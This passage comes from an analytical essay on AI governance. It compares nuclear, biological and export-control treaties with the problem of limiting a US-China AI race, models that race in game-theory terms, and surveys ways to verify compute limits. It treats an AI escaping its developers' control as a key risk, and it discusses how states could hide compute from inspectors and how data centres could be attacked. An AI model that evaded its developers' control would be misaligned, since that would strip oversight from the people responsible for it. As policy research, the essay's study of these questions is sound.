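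The end of New START is a better test of whether its limits held down the American and Russian arsenals than its survival was. If they did, deployments should now grow, and SIPRI expects both countries to increase them. Neither can do so quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that adding warheads to American submarines would take many months and reopening spare missile silos would take several years. If both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation's analysts thought that highly unlikely. Even an increase would not prove that the treaty had limited deployments, because China's growing nuclear arsenal gives the United States a separate reason to expand.

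### Biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention also permits protective work, such as developing vaccines, which can use the same germs and equipment as weapons work.

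The Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that President Nixon had already renounced in 1969 and that American officials thought added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own programme. It set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, and the wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the programme's scale only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

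A realist would say that the superpowers followed their interests and that the treaty changed nothing except what the Soviet Union had to hide. An institutionalist would say that cheating was predictable because nobody could detect it quickly. Both theories can explain the failure, so it doesn't favour either, but one detail supports the institutionalists. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, believed the United States also had a secret programme until he visited American laboratories in 1991 and found no sign of one. Regular visits might have weakened one Soviet argument for cheating, but they would not have removed the military's interest in the weapons.

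Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, have been good at confirming the weapons that governments declared but much worse at finding hidden ones. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But Syria used sarin in 2017 after claiming to have given up its chemical weapons, and Britain concluded that Russia used a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018.

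In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of declarations and visits for biological weapons. Its officials argued that the system would not catch cheats but could expose American companies' secrets. Their first objection was serious, because a weapons laboratory can be small and look like a vaccine laboratory.

### Denying technology to a rival

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, restricted sales to the Soviet bloc and China from 1950 without a treaty. By the end, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and most of NATO. They kept common lists of arms, nuclear equipment and goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell anything on the strictest list.

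Governments are tempted to cheat on a denial agreement because each would like the others to hold back while its own companies make the sale. CoCom's lists and reviews helped limit cheating because every member could see what the rest wanted to export. In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno found that allies followed Washington more readily when it kept strictly to its own rules. Cooperation weakened in the 1970s, when the United States was asking for many exceptions. American power alone can't explain why allies cooperated more at some times than at others.

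Still, the allies needed a reason to bear the cost. Britain dropped CoCom's tighter restrictions on China in 1957, over American objections, and other members followed. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union machine tools and control systems for making quieter submarine propellers. CoCom didn't catch the sale in time. After it became public in 1987, pressure from the US Congress did more than CoCom to make Japan tighten its export controls.

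The embargo probably slowed Soviet technology, but nobody knows by how much. Soviet engineers copied IBM mainframes, and the KGB stole Western designs on a large scale, which suggests that Western technology was hard to buy. But Soviet factories had little incentive to adopt new technology even when they could get it.

CoCom closed in March 1994, little more than two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. That timing strongly supports the realist view that a common enemy had held it together. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, has 42 members, including Russia but not China. They agree on lists of sensitive goods and tell one another about some sales and refusals, but each decides for itself what to export. Changing the lists requires consensus, which became a serious obstacle after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so several members introduced matching controls of their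 own. Institutionalists can explain why Wassenaar's weaker rules do less, but members accepted those rules because they no longer had a shared target.

### What carries over to AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them stress differences, such as AI's private developers, its rapid change, and governments' lack of a shared experience of its dangers comparable to Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is a fair reason to study the cases, but they are not strong evidence because, as some of the reviewed works acknowledge, the nuclear age happened only once, and nobody can observe how it would have gone without its treaties.

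The lesson most likely to carry over to AI is that a state that is behind will resist a rule that keeps it there, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, Japan did in 1934 and China still does with warheads. Boudreaux and colleagues draw the same warning for AI from the Baruch Plan, and it applies to a freeze on compute. But Japan's acceptance of a 60% ratio in 1922 shows that compensation can make an unequal cap tolerable for a while. For AI, compensation might be access to foreign chips or a higher permitted rate of growth for the side that is behind.

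Nuclear caps may have been easier to accept than AI caps would be, because once each superpower could destroy the other after absorbing an attack, an extra hundred warheads changed little and a small disadvantage was bearable. This lowered k, Grieco's term for a state's sensitivity to relative gains. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers reached this mutual vulnerability. Nobody knows whether AI has a level beyond which more capability adds little to security. If it doesn't, each small lead could matter, and a rough limit would satisfy neither side.

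Controlling nuclear material limits the number of bombs because every bomb needs its own material. Several of the works Hatz reviewed compare chips with uranium, but a state's supply of chips limits only how large a model it can train and how many copies it can run at once. Other people can still copy the finished file. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on compute, accept that published model weights have no close nuclear parallel and that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation for inspectors to detect.

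Biological weapons are therefore a closer comparison to AI than missiles are in one important way. A vaccine laboratory, like a data centre, can do military work without looking any different from outside. New START's inspectors had an easier job because they could count warheads. A ban on military AI without checks would invite the same suspicion that Alibek had, and the same cheating.

The speed of AI progress also weakens the comparison. A ceiling of 1,550 warheads meant much the same in 2026 as it had in 2010. A fixed ceiling on compute would not, partly because improved software could let a state do more with the same chips. The naval treaty may be a better guide. When it limited battleships, the navies put their money into cruisers, and AI developers could similarly move their effort to whatever an agreement left out.

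A state trying to deny AI technology to a rival would have to contend with companies as well as the rival government. CoCom had to restrain exporters such as Toshiba Machine, whereas the superpowers ran their own nuclear weapons programmes and could order them to stop. Secrecy offers only limited help. Ord, also covered in Hatz's review, notes that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, and expects rivals to stay close behind any leading AI project for the same reason. If Ord is right, a state that denied its rival chips might gain some time but couldn't count on a long monopoly.

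Shocks can make governments consider rules they would normally dismiss. Zaidi and Dafoe found that proposals for international control of the atomic bomb received serious consideration between 1944 and 1951, when the weapon was new and frightening. The closest American precedent for sharing control of a powerful technology came from that period, and it failed. The rules that lasted longer came decades later, after both superpowers had built large arsenals and come close to war over Cuba in 1962.

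## Would both sides rather avoid an AI race?

Unlike a warhead, which mainly endangers the enemy, a very powerful AI system could also endanger the country that built it, because its developers might lose control of it. Two rival governments could therefore both lose by racing, even if neither attacked the other. If they see it that way, and each would rather hold back as long as the other does, an international rule mainly needs to reassure each government that the other is holding back. If each is tempted to race even when the other holds back, the rule needs punishments.

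### One race, two games

Suppose the United States and China can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it wins and gets 10, and the other gets −5. If both race, each wins half the time. But if either side races, there is a chance q of a disaster that leaves both with −50 instead.

| A government | Its rival | Government's payoff if q is 5% | Government's payoff if q is 20% |
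|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 7 | −2 |
| Holds back | Races | −7.25 | −14 |
| Races | Races | −0.13 | −8 |

When q is 5%, a government that races alone gets 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50, or 7, which is more than the 3 it gets from joint restraint. Racing is also the better choice if the rival races, so this is a prisoner's dilemma and both sides race. Under the repeated-game condition, the threat of retaliation could sustain restraint if both governments put a weight of at least 0.56 on the future. But that condition applies only if a government can retaliate in later rounds, and the winner of an AI race might be too strong to punish.

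When q is 20%, racing alone yields −2, so a government would rather hold back if its rival does. If its rival races, it would rather race too, because racing then yields −8 and holding back yields −14. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Either joint restraint or a race is stable once both sides expect it.

The game switches from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma when q = 7/60, or about 12%, where the payoff from racing alone is exactly 3. The loser's payoff of −5 doesn't affect this threshold. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay from 2026, makes the same point with similar payoffs. Fear of losing therefore can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make each side want more confidence that the other will hold back. When q is 20%, holding back leaves a government 5 better off than racing if its rival also holds back,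 and 6 worse off if the rival races. It should hold back only if it thinks the rival is more than 55% likely to do the same.

| Chance of disaster, q | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|
| 5% | No likelihood is enough |
| 12% | 97% |
| 15% | 76% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 30% | 32% |

Just above the switch, a rule has to provide near-certainty. When the danger is greater, it can work with much weaker assurances.

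### What the published models found

Later models of AI races build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is the probability that its AI is safe. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

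Suppose two teams are racing to build AI, enmity is at its maximum of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either team's capability, and 67% if both teams know both. If enmity falls to 0.5, those figures drop to 0% and 42%. With five teams at maximum enmity, none of which knows any team's capability, the chance is 80%. The percentages depend on made-up units and aren't forecasts, but they show that hostility and extra competitors make the race more dangerous. Knowledge can also make it more dangerous, because a team that learns its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners.

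In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. They measure a race's decisiveness by how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 95% chance when it is 6. More decisive races were usually more dangerous. Races were safer when two states knew each other's capabilities than when each knew only its own, except when decisiveness was high. A state has less reason to take risks if it learns that it is far ahead or far behind, and more reason if it learns that the race is close.

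This complicates Keohane's view that information helps states cooperate. In a trust dilemma, governments need to know whether the rival is holding back. Learning how capable it is may make matters worse, and research groups already publish estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models. Emery-Xu and colleagues also used historical examples, such as the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, when the Air Force greatly overestimated Soviet production. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The build-up shows that a mistaken belief can speed up an arms race, but it is little evidence of whether engineers took fewer precautions.

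Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing undermines itself. Its advocates assume that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that it could do so only if it improved very quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it, and losing control would be catastrophic. A race could also lead to war, and winning could give a few people enough power to override democracy at home. The paper concludes that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather avoid a race if it trusted the other to do the same.

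In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A government with those payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will, so even weak inspections might be enough. But the payoffs are only illustrative, and they take no position on how likely loss of control is, although which of the two games applies depends on it. Their point about democracy is also less persuasive to leaders who expect to be among the few in control.

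Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave both possibilities open. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. They assume that exactly one country develops it first, and that a country can either proceed at a normal pace or accelerate by spending less on safety. Joint restraint is stable if

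c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Here A and B are the payoffs for coming first and second, x is the chance that a cautious country beats one that accelerates, and c is each country's loss from the extra danger. If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and x is 25%, restraint holds only when c is above 2. In a version where AGI might arrive in any round, restraint is easier if cautious development also earns more before AGI arrives. Restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer because those earnings matter less. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

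The leader and the laggard may not have the same reasons to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a state can either race, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pause to make its AI safe. It calculates how bad a disaster would have to be, compared with the value of a safe win, for a state to prefer pausing. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about who will win.

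| Cost of a disaster, as a multiple of the value of a safe win | Evenly matched states | One state is an 88% favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Trust dilemma | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 5 | Trust dilemma | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The favourite in an AI race can be careful and still win, but the laggard may have to cut corners on safety to have any chance. A treaty between the United States and China might therefore be less able to constrain whichever side thought it was losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races, found that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

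The bottom row of the table is less relevant to a real moratorium. In this model, a state that pauses keeps competing safely and has an 18% chance of beating an evenly matched rival that races, whereas a state that had stopped its AI programme would have no chance. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but readers can check the result from the published formulas.

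### Why the danger may not deter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic and expects that even serious accidents won't stop a race that has begun. If one state deploys an unsafe AGI, both suffer the disaster, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect how each state compares going first with going second. The same is true in the opening example. If the rival races, racing is worth 7.5 × (1 − q) more than holding back, whether the disaster is a loss of 50 or 5,000.

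Tan's analysis is consistent with the trust dilemma because it compares going first with going second and leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. Restraint can still be stable if both states expect it, but once each believes the other is racing, neither will stop alone, even if the danger is greater.

Fear of disaster can even speed up a race. Suppose a government thinks its own AI would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, counted as a loss of 50, and its rival's AI would have a 20% chance. Getting there first then seems to reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, which is worth an extra 5 (0.1 × 50) on top of the prize. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each presented their company as a safer developer than its rivals. If every competitor thinks it is the safest, each has a reason to hurry, even though they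 can't all be right.

Tan's remedies include making developers liable for unsafe deployment and requiring the winner to share the prize. In the opening example, if the winner had to give the loser half of its 10, the winner would get 5 and the loser 0. The race would then become a trust dilemma at a q of about 4% instead of 12%. Sharing could therefore make restraint stable even if neither government became more worried about disaster. But a state that had just won a decisive advantage could refuse to share, which is the commitment problem again.

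Giving the laggard benefits in advance avoids that difficulty. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar exchange, in which the shared benefit is civilian nuclear technology. The overlap between civilian and military AI would make such a trade harder.

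### Is there one decisive prize?

Most of these models assume that coming first matters a great deal. Katzke and Futerman set out two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Capability would have to jump suddenly, because otherwise rivals could keep up or intervene in time. The new system would also have to defeat rivals' nuclear deterrents, for instance by finding their submarines or stopping their missiles.

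The best argument for a sudden jump is that AI could speed up AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think this may already have begun, because AI coding agents now do much of the engineering. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But this is a forecast, and inventions still have to go through procurement and production before they change the balance of power.

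Fearon, in RAND's collection on the AGI race, doubted that even superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures that nuclear states would take. Others expect spies to close any gap. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and argues that giving up safety rules for such a brief lead makes no sense. That evidence is strong for today's models but weaker for a system that could improve itself, because the leader might move further ahead while its rivals were copying the previous version.

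A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If winning is worth 6 instead of 10 and losing is worth 2 instead of −5, the switch to a trust dilemma comes at a q of about 5%. When q is 12%, a government needs to be only 32% sure that its rival will show restraint, instead of 97%. However, Katzke and Futerman's argument suggests that the prize and the disaster would shrink together, since a system too weak to dominate the world would also do less damage if it escaped control. If the loss from disaster also fell from 50 to 25, the switch would come at about 10%, close to the original threshold. Doubts about a decisive prize therefore make losing less frightening but may not make racing much less tempting.

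### Do governments agree on the danger?

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same view of the risks. If they don't, the more optimistic one decides the outcome. If Washington puts q at 5% and Beijing puts it at 20%, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, knowing this, will race too. Restraint works only if both estimates are above the level where racing stops being the best choice regardless of what the other side does, and each government knows that the other's is.

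Published estimates are close to that point. According to the 2026 essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that it isn't zero. In the opening example, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when q is 10% and a trust dilemma when q is 12%. Nobody can measure the danger that precisely, so two governments with the same evidence could easily think they were playing different games.

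Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. They cite the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI safety, the summit that Britain hosted the same year and the safety institutes that followed. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in 2026 he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report. They think China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, Washington may be racing toward a goal that China isn't pursuing as urgently.

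Einstein had a similar regret about the atomic bomb. He said after the war that he would have done nothing for the project if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

### Do firms or states choose?

In each of these models, a country is a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues concede that elections and rivalries inside a country may push its government away from its long-term interest. Companies also have their own payoffs, since a company could gain most of the profit from winning while the public would suffer most of the harm from a disaster.

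At home, though, governments can enforce rules. If the United States made its companies liable for unsafe systems, no company would have to trust its competitors to comply. Companies resist such rules, and Abiri describes how American officials and firms present regulation as a gift to China. An international agreement would weaken that argument, because American companies could no longer say that their Chinese rivals were free to do what American law forbade.

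The number of governments also matters, because with more than two, one racer could ruin restraint for everyone. Most of the recent models have two players, on the grounds that few countries have enough computing power to compete. Suppose that q is 15%, so that a government needs to be 76% sure that nobody else will race, and that each rival is 90% likely to hold back. A government with two rivals can be 81% sure, but one with three can be only 73% sure. Snidal found that relative gains matter less when there are more states, but here more states make restraint more fragile. Two great powers may therefore have a better chance of agreeing now than several would later.

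### Realists and institutionalists with the same payoffs

A realist can accept every number in the opening example and still expect a race. When q is 20%, each government has to be more than 55% sure that the other will hold back, and realists think governments rarely can be. Katzke and Futerman show how this could lead even a cautious state to race. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. So it builds, although it would prefer that nobody did.

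Realists can also question the payoffs. Under Grieco's formula, a government that races alone when q is 20% gets −2 + 12k, where k is its sensitivity to relative gains. If k is above 0.42, this exceeds the 3 from joint restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. As in the repeated game, this doesn't happen if states only fear falling behind, as defensive realists think. The game then still switches at a q of 12%, but the confidence each side needs rises from 55% to 71% if k is 1. Katzke and Futerman assume defensive realism, so offensive realists have reason to reject their conclusion.

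Institutionalists would focus on the beliefs. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States would hold back if an agreement persuaded it that China's chance of building superintelligence was 5% instead of 20%. The agreement would have constrained the United States without changing its interests or power. Institutions could also have scientists from both countries study the danger together, which might bring the two governments' estimates of q closer.

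Katzke and Futerman go further and suggest that such an agreement might need little enforcement, since neither side would want to break it. That is probably too optimistic, because the danger can change. If a pause gave researchers time to make AI safer, q would fall. Once it fell below 12% in the opening example, each government would be tempted to race even if it trusted the other completely. The agreement would then need punishments as well as reassurance.

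## Could states check that others keep an AI agreement?

Reassurance and punishment both depend on each government knowing whether the other is keeping its word. Inspectors could find out if they were free to go anywhere and read anything, but no great power would let them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this refusal is the main reason states seldom limit their weapons.

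### How much can inspectors see?

Coe and Vaynman point out that fear of cheating can't fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state could end that fear by opening its bases and factories to inspectors. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Checks therefore have to reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learned than keep the deal.

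The earlier repeated game illustrates both limits in simplified form. With the same payoffs (3 for mutual restraint, 5 for cheating and 1 once the deal collapses) and each year given 0.9 times the weight of the year before, a state gains nothing by cheating if inspectors have at least an 11% chance each year of catching it. Suppose that complete access would make detection certain but would also give the inspecting state secrets worth 100, and that partial access reduces both in proportion. Once the chance of detection rises above 16%, the inspecting state gains more by breaking the deal and using the secrets, so the deal works only if that chance is between 11% and 16%.

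In the earlier notation, with G for the value of the secrets, the inspection levels that satisfy both sides range from (1−δ)(T−R)/[δ(R−P)] to [R−(1−δ)T−δP]/[(1−δ)G]. If the first number is larger than the second, no such level exists.

| Value of the secrets that full access would reveal | Workable chance of detection if cheating pays 5 | If cheating pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% to 100% | 39% to 100% |
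| 20 | 11% to 80% | 39% to 55% |
| 100 | 11% to 16% | None |
| 200 | None | None |

States can avoid the problem when they can see enough from outside to check compliance. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal, and the naval limits of the 1920s are an example. Between the wars, Britain refused wider inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed Washington would use their findings to overthrow the government. These cases support the theory, although a government that dislikes a deal for other reasons can also use security as an excuse.

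The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is harsher when the limited item is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and when other secrets are close by. AI has most of these features, and inspectors would often have to examine the most valuable secret in a data centre. Private firms run many of the largest data centres, which helps because inspections of civilian sites reveal fewer military secrets. That advantage shrinks as armed forces start to use the same machines.

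### Counting chips and data centres

Large data centres are the closest equivalent in AI to the shipyards of the 1920s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling units like those of a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that reads satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though the sample included only four smaller sites.

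Counting a country's chips is harder. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute.

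New chips are easier to track because making them depends on a few factories in Taiwan, machines from one Dutch firm, and special memory that only three firms make. Officials could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a data centre, which would work even if data centres became small. For chips made in China, officials would need access to Chinese factories.

A register of sites would reveal little about how a country's AI works, but a rival could use it as a list of targets. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more. An accurate Chinese register would also show how many smuggled chips China holds, which could help the United States cut off the supply.

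### Detecting large training runs

A satellite can show that a data centre is busy but not what it is computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to find out. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, spies and interviews with staff.

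If inspectors used power meters, a company would first declare what it had run. Inspectors would repeat part of that work on computers they trusted and check that the results matched. They would then compare the total declared work with the electricity used. If a data centre had used enough electricity for 100 units of work and the company had declared 60, the company would have to explain the other 40.

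These checks involve the company's code, training data and model weights, which a rival would most like to steal. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way to do them without handing over any of it:

1. Trusted equipment in the data centre turns each piece of data into a short code, a kind of fingerprint that doesn't reveal the data.
2. The inspected state later takes the data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
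3. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprints, so the state can't swap in something harmless.
4. They run the agreed tests, and the two governments see only the results.

Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Adding new security features to chips would take years, while separate recording devices might take only months to design and install. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and expect that cheats could evade all the equipment until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower schemes and interviews could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic design for a recording device and doesn't deal with undeclared chips.

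The London think tank Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights and training processes. A neutral data centre is meant to make such access unnecessary, but China would still have to trust its building, equipment and software. A flaw in any of them could expose China's best models.

### Checking what a model is used for

Some checks on models already work. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. Each party could inspect the test's code, which then ran on private data from several organisations without revealing any organisation's data to the others. Demonstrations like this depend on confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that protects data while the chip processes it.

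The tester has secrets to protect too, because a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who saw the questions in advance could train the model to pass. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but doubts it would withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it. It therefore isn't ready for the models that matter most to a treaty between them.

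Rules on military use are even harder to check. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions that involve AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. A rival that watches a missile launch can't tell whether an officer or a computer approved it. To find out, it would need to see inside the command system, which no general would want an enemy to do. Harack and colleagues expect only limited checks on AI weapons even after five years of work.

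### Detecting theft and copying

Someone who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, is a little easier to spot, because the copier has to ask the model many questions and the owner can look for suspicious patterns. But investigators would need a rival's training data to prove that it had trained its own model on the answers.

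The fingerprints in the neutral data centre would identify an exact copy of a stolen model. They wouldn't match if the thief had trained the model a little further, because even a small change to a file produces a different fingerprint. They also couldn't identify a model kept on undeclared chips, so investigators would still depend on spies and whistleblowers.

Governments are therefore more likely to cooperate against theft with their friends than with the suspected thief. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners promised to work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Even sharing safety methods can be risky. Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety assistance, which Hatz reviewed, found that sharing more complex technology required a lot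 of trust because each side might reveal sensitive information.

### Hidden sites and falling compute needs

Rules based on compute weaken as developers learn to do more with less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including better algorithms, distillation and letting a model work longer on each question. Developers can also train a finished model further, usually with less than 1% of the compute used in its original training.

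Four published proposals would ban training runs above ceilings that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which has the lowest ceiling, estimates that 16 H100 chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week. At that rate, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would break the lowest ceiling in about a day and the highest in about three years. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, the highest ceiling would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁵ after five years to keep the same ability out of reach, and the hidden site could break it in five weeks.

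The 2025 proposal is meant to stay ahead of this by setting its ceiling below the level that looks dangerous today. It would also require monitoring of runs above 10²² operations, so that officials would notice if small models became more capable, and restrict research on better algorithms. The low ceiling would allow more time, but inspectors would have more sites to find. A ban on research would also require them to watch people as well as chips.

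Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if officials tracked every new chip, they would have to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. But they conclude that nobody could rule out that a state was hiding sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Whistleblowers could help, especially at large sites. If each employee had a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, a site with 200 staff would have an 87% chance of being reported that year, compared with 18% for a site with 20.

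An 18% chance would be enough in the first column of the table above but not in the second. It would also be too low if a cheat could win within months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how the time to respond may shrink during a pause in AI development. In its example, one country is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the lagging country could catch up in less than six months if it secretly resumed work.

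Inspectors would therefore have to work faster and at greater expense. Gan calculates that the agreement can last until about month 19, after which the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to at least one of the countries. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until about month 32, still short of the five-year pause called for in one proposal he examines. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would fail from the start. These dates depend on assumed payoffs, and Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets it exposes, which would make an agreement harder to sustain. A limit on new chips would give governments more time, because growth in compute shortens the time they have to respond.

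### Signals of restraint

A government that can't get an agreement can still try to convince its rivals that it doesn't want to dominate them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could do this if other countries feared that AI was about to give it a decisive advantage. The aim would be to stop a frightened rival from attacking first, which is the danger in Powell's commitment problem.

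Suppose that a rival would lose 10 by going to war now and 50 if the United States later dominated it. It has reason to attack if it thinks domination is more than 20% likely. If it is 80% sure that an advantage large enough for domination is possible, 80% sure that the Americans will get it and 80% sure that they would use it, the chance of domination is 51%. Lowering only the last figure to 30% would reduce the chance to 19%, so a signal of American restraint doesn't have to remove all doubt to make attacking a worse choice than waiting.

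But an aggressive government also wants to avoid an early attack, so it would make the same gestures as a peaceful one and abandon them later. Money it has already spent on them won't hold it back. In Patell and Guest's model, a signal works on such a government only if it would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as it would gain from domination. AI might also make the country so rich that a penalty that seems huge today would hardly matter. A later president might also have different aims.

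| Step | What it would cost the United States | Why a rival might doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Make public pledges and hold regular talks | Its reputation, if it broke them | A dominant country might not care about its reputation |
| Train its AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty | Some military uses of the models | Engineers could undo the training or build secret models without it |
| Appoint officials with a record of restraint | A narrower choice of people | Officials leave, and power may change them |
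| Require Congress to approve a first strike | Speed, secrecy and presidential freedom | A covert or automated attack might fall outside the law |
| Keep chips in a country that could seize them | Control of valuable equipment | It might take them back by force |
| Build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks | The option of using them first | It might trick the sensors or keep other weapons |
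| Install switches that disable key systems after a first strike | The risk of a disastrous false alarm | It might build new systems without the switches |

Patell and Guest describe the last three steps as speculative and far outside current policy. They expect the other steps to work best in combination, and only if rivals are already unsure about American power and intentions. Steps that limit what AI can do also need checking, because a rival would have to know that the models it could see were harmless and that there were no other models in a hidden data centre.

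### Which rules could states check?

Harack and colleagues compared several kinds of agreement.

| Agreement | Could states check it now? | After about five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the giver can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
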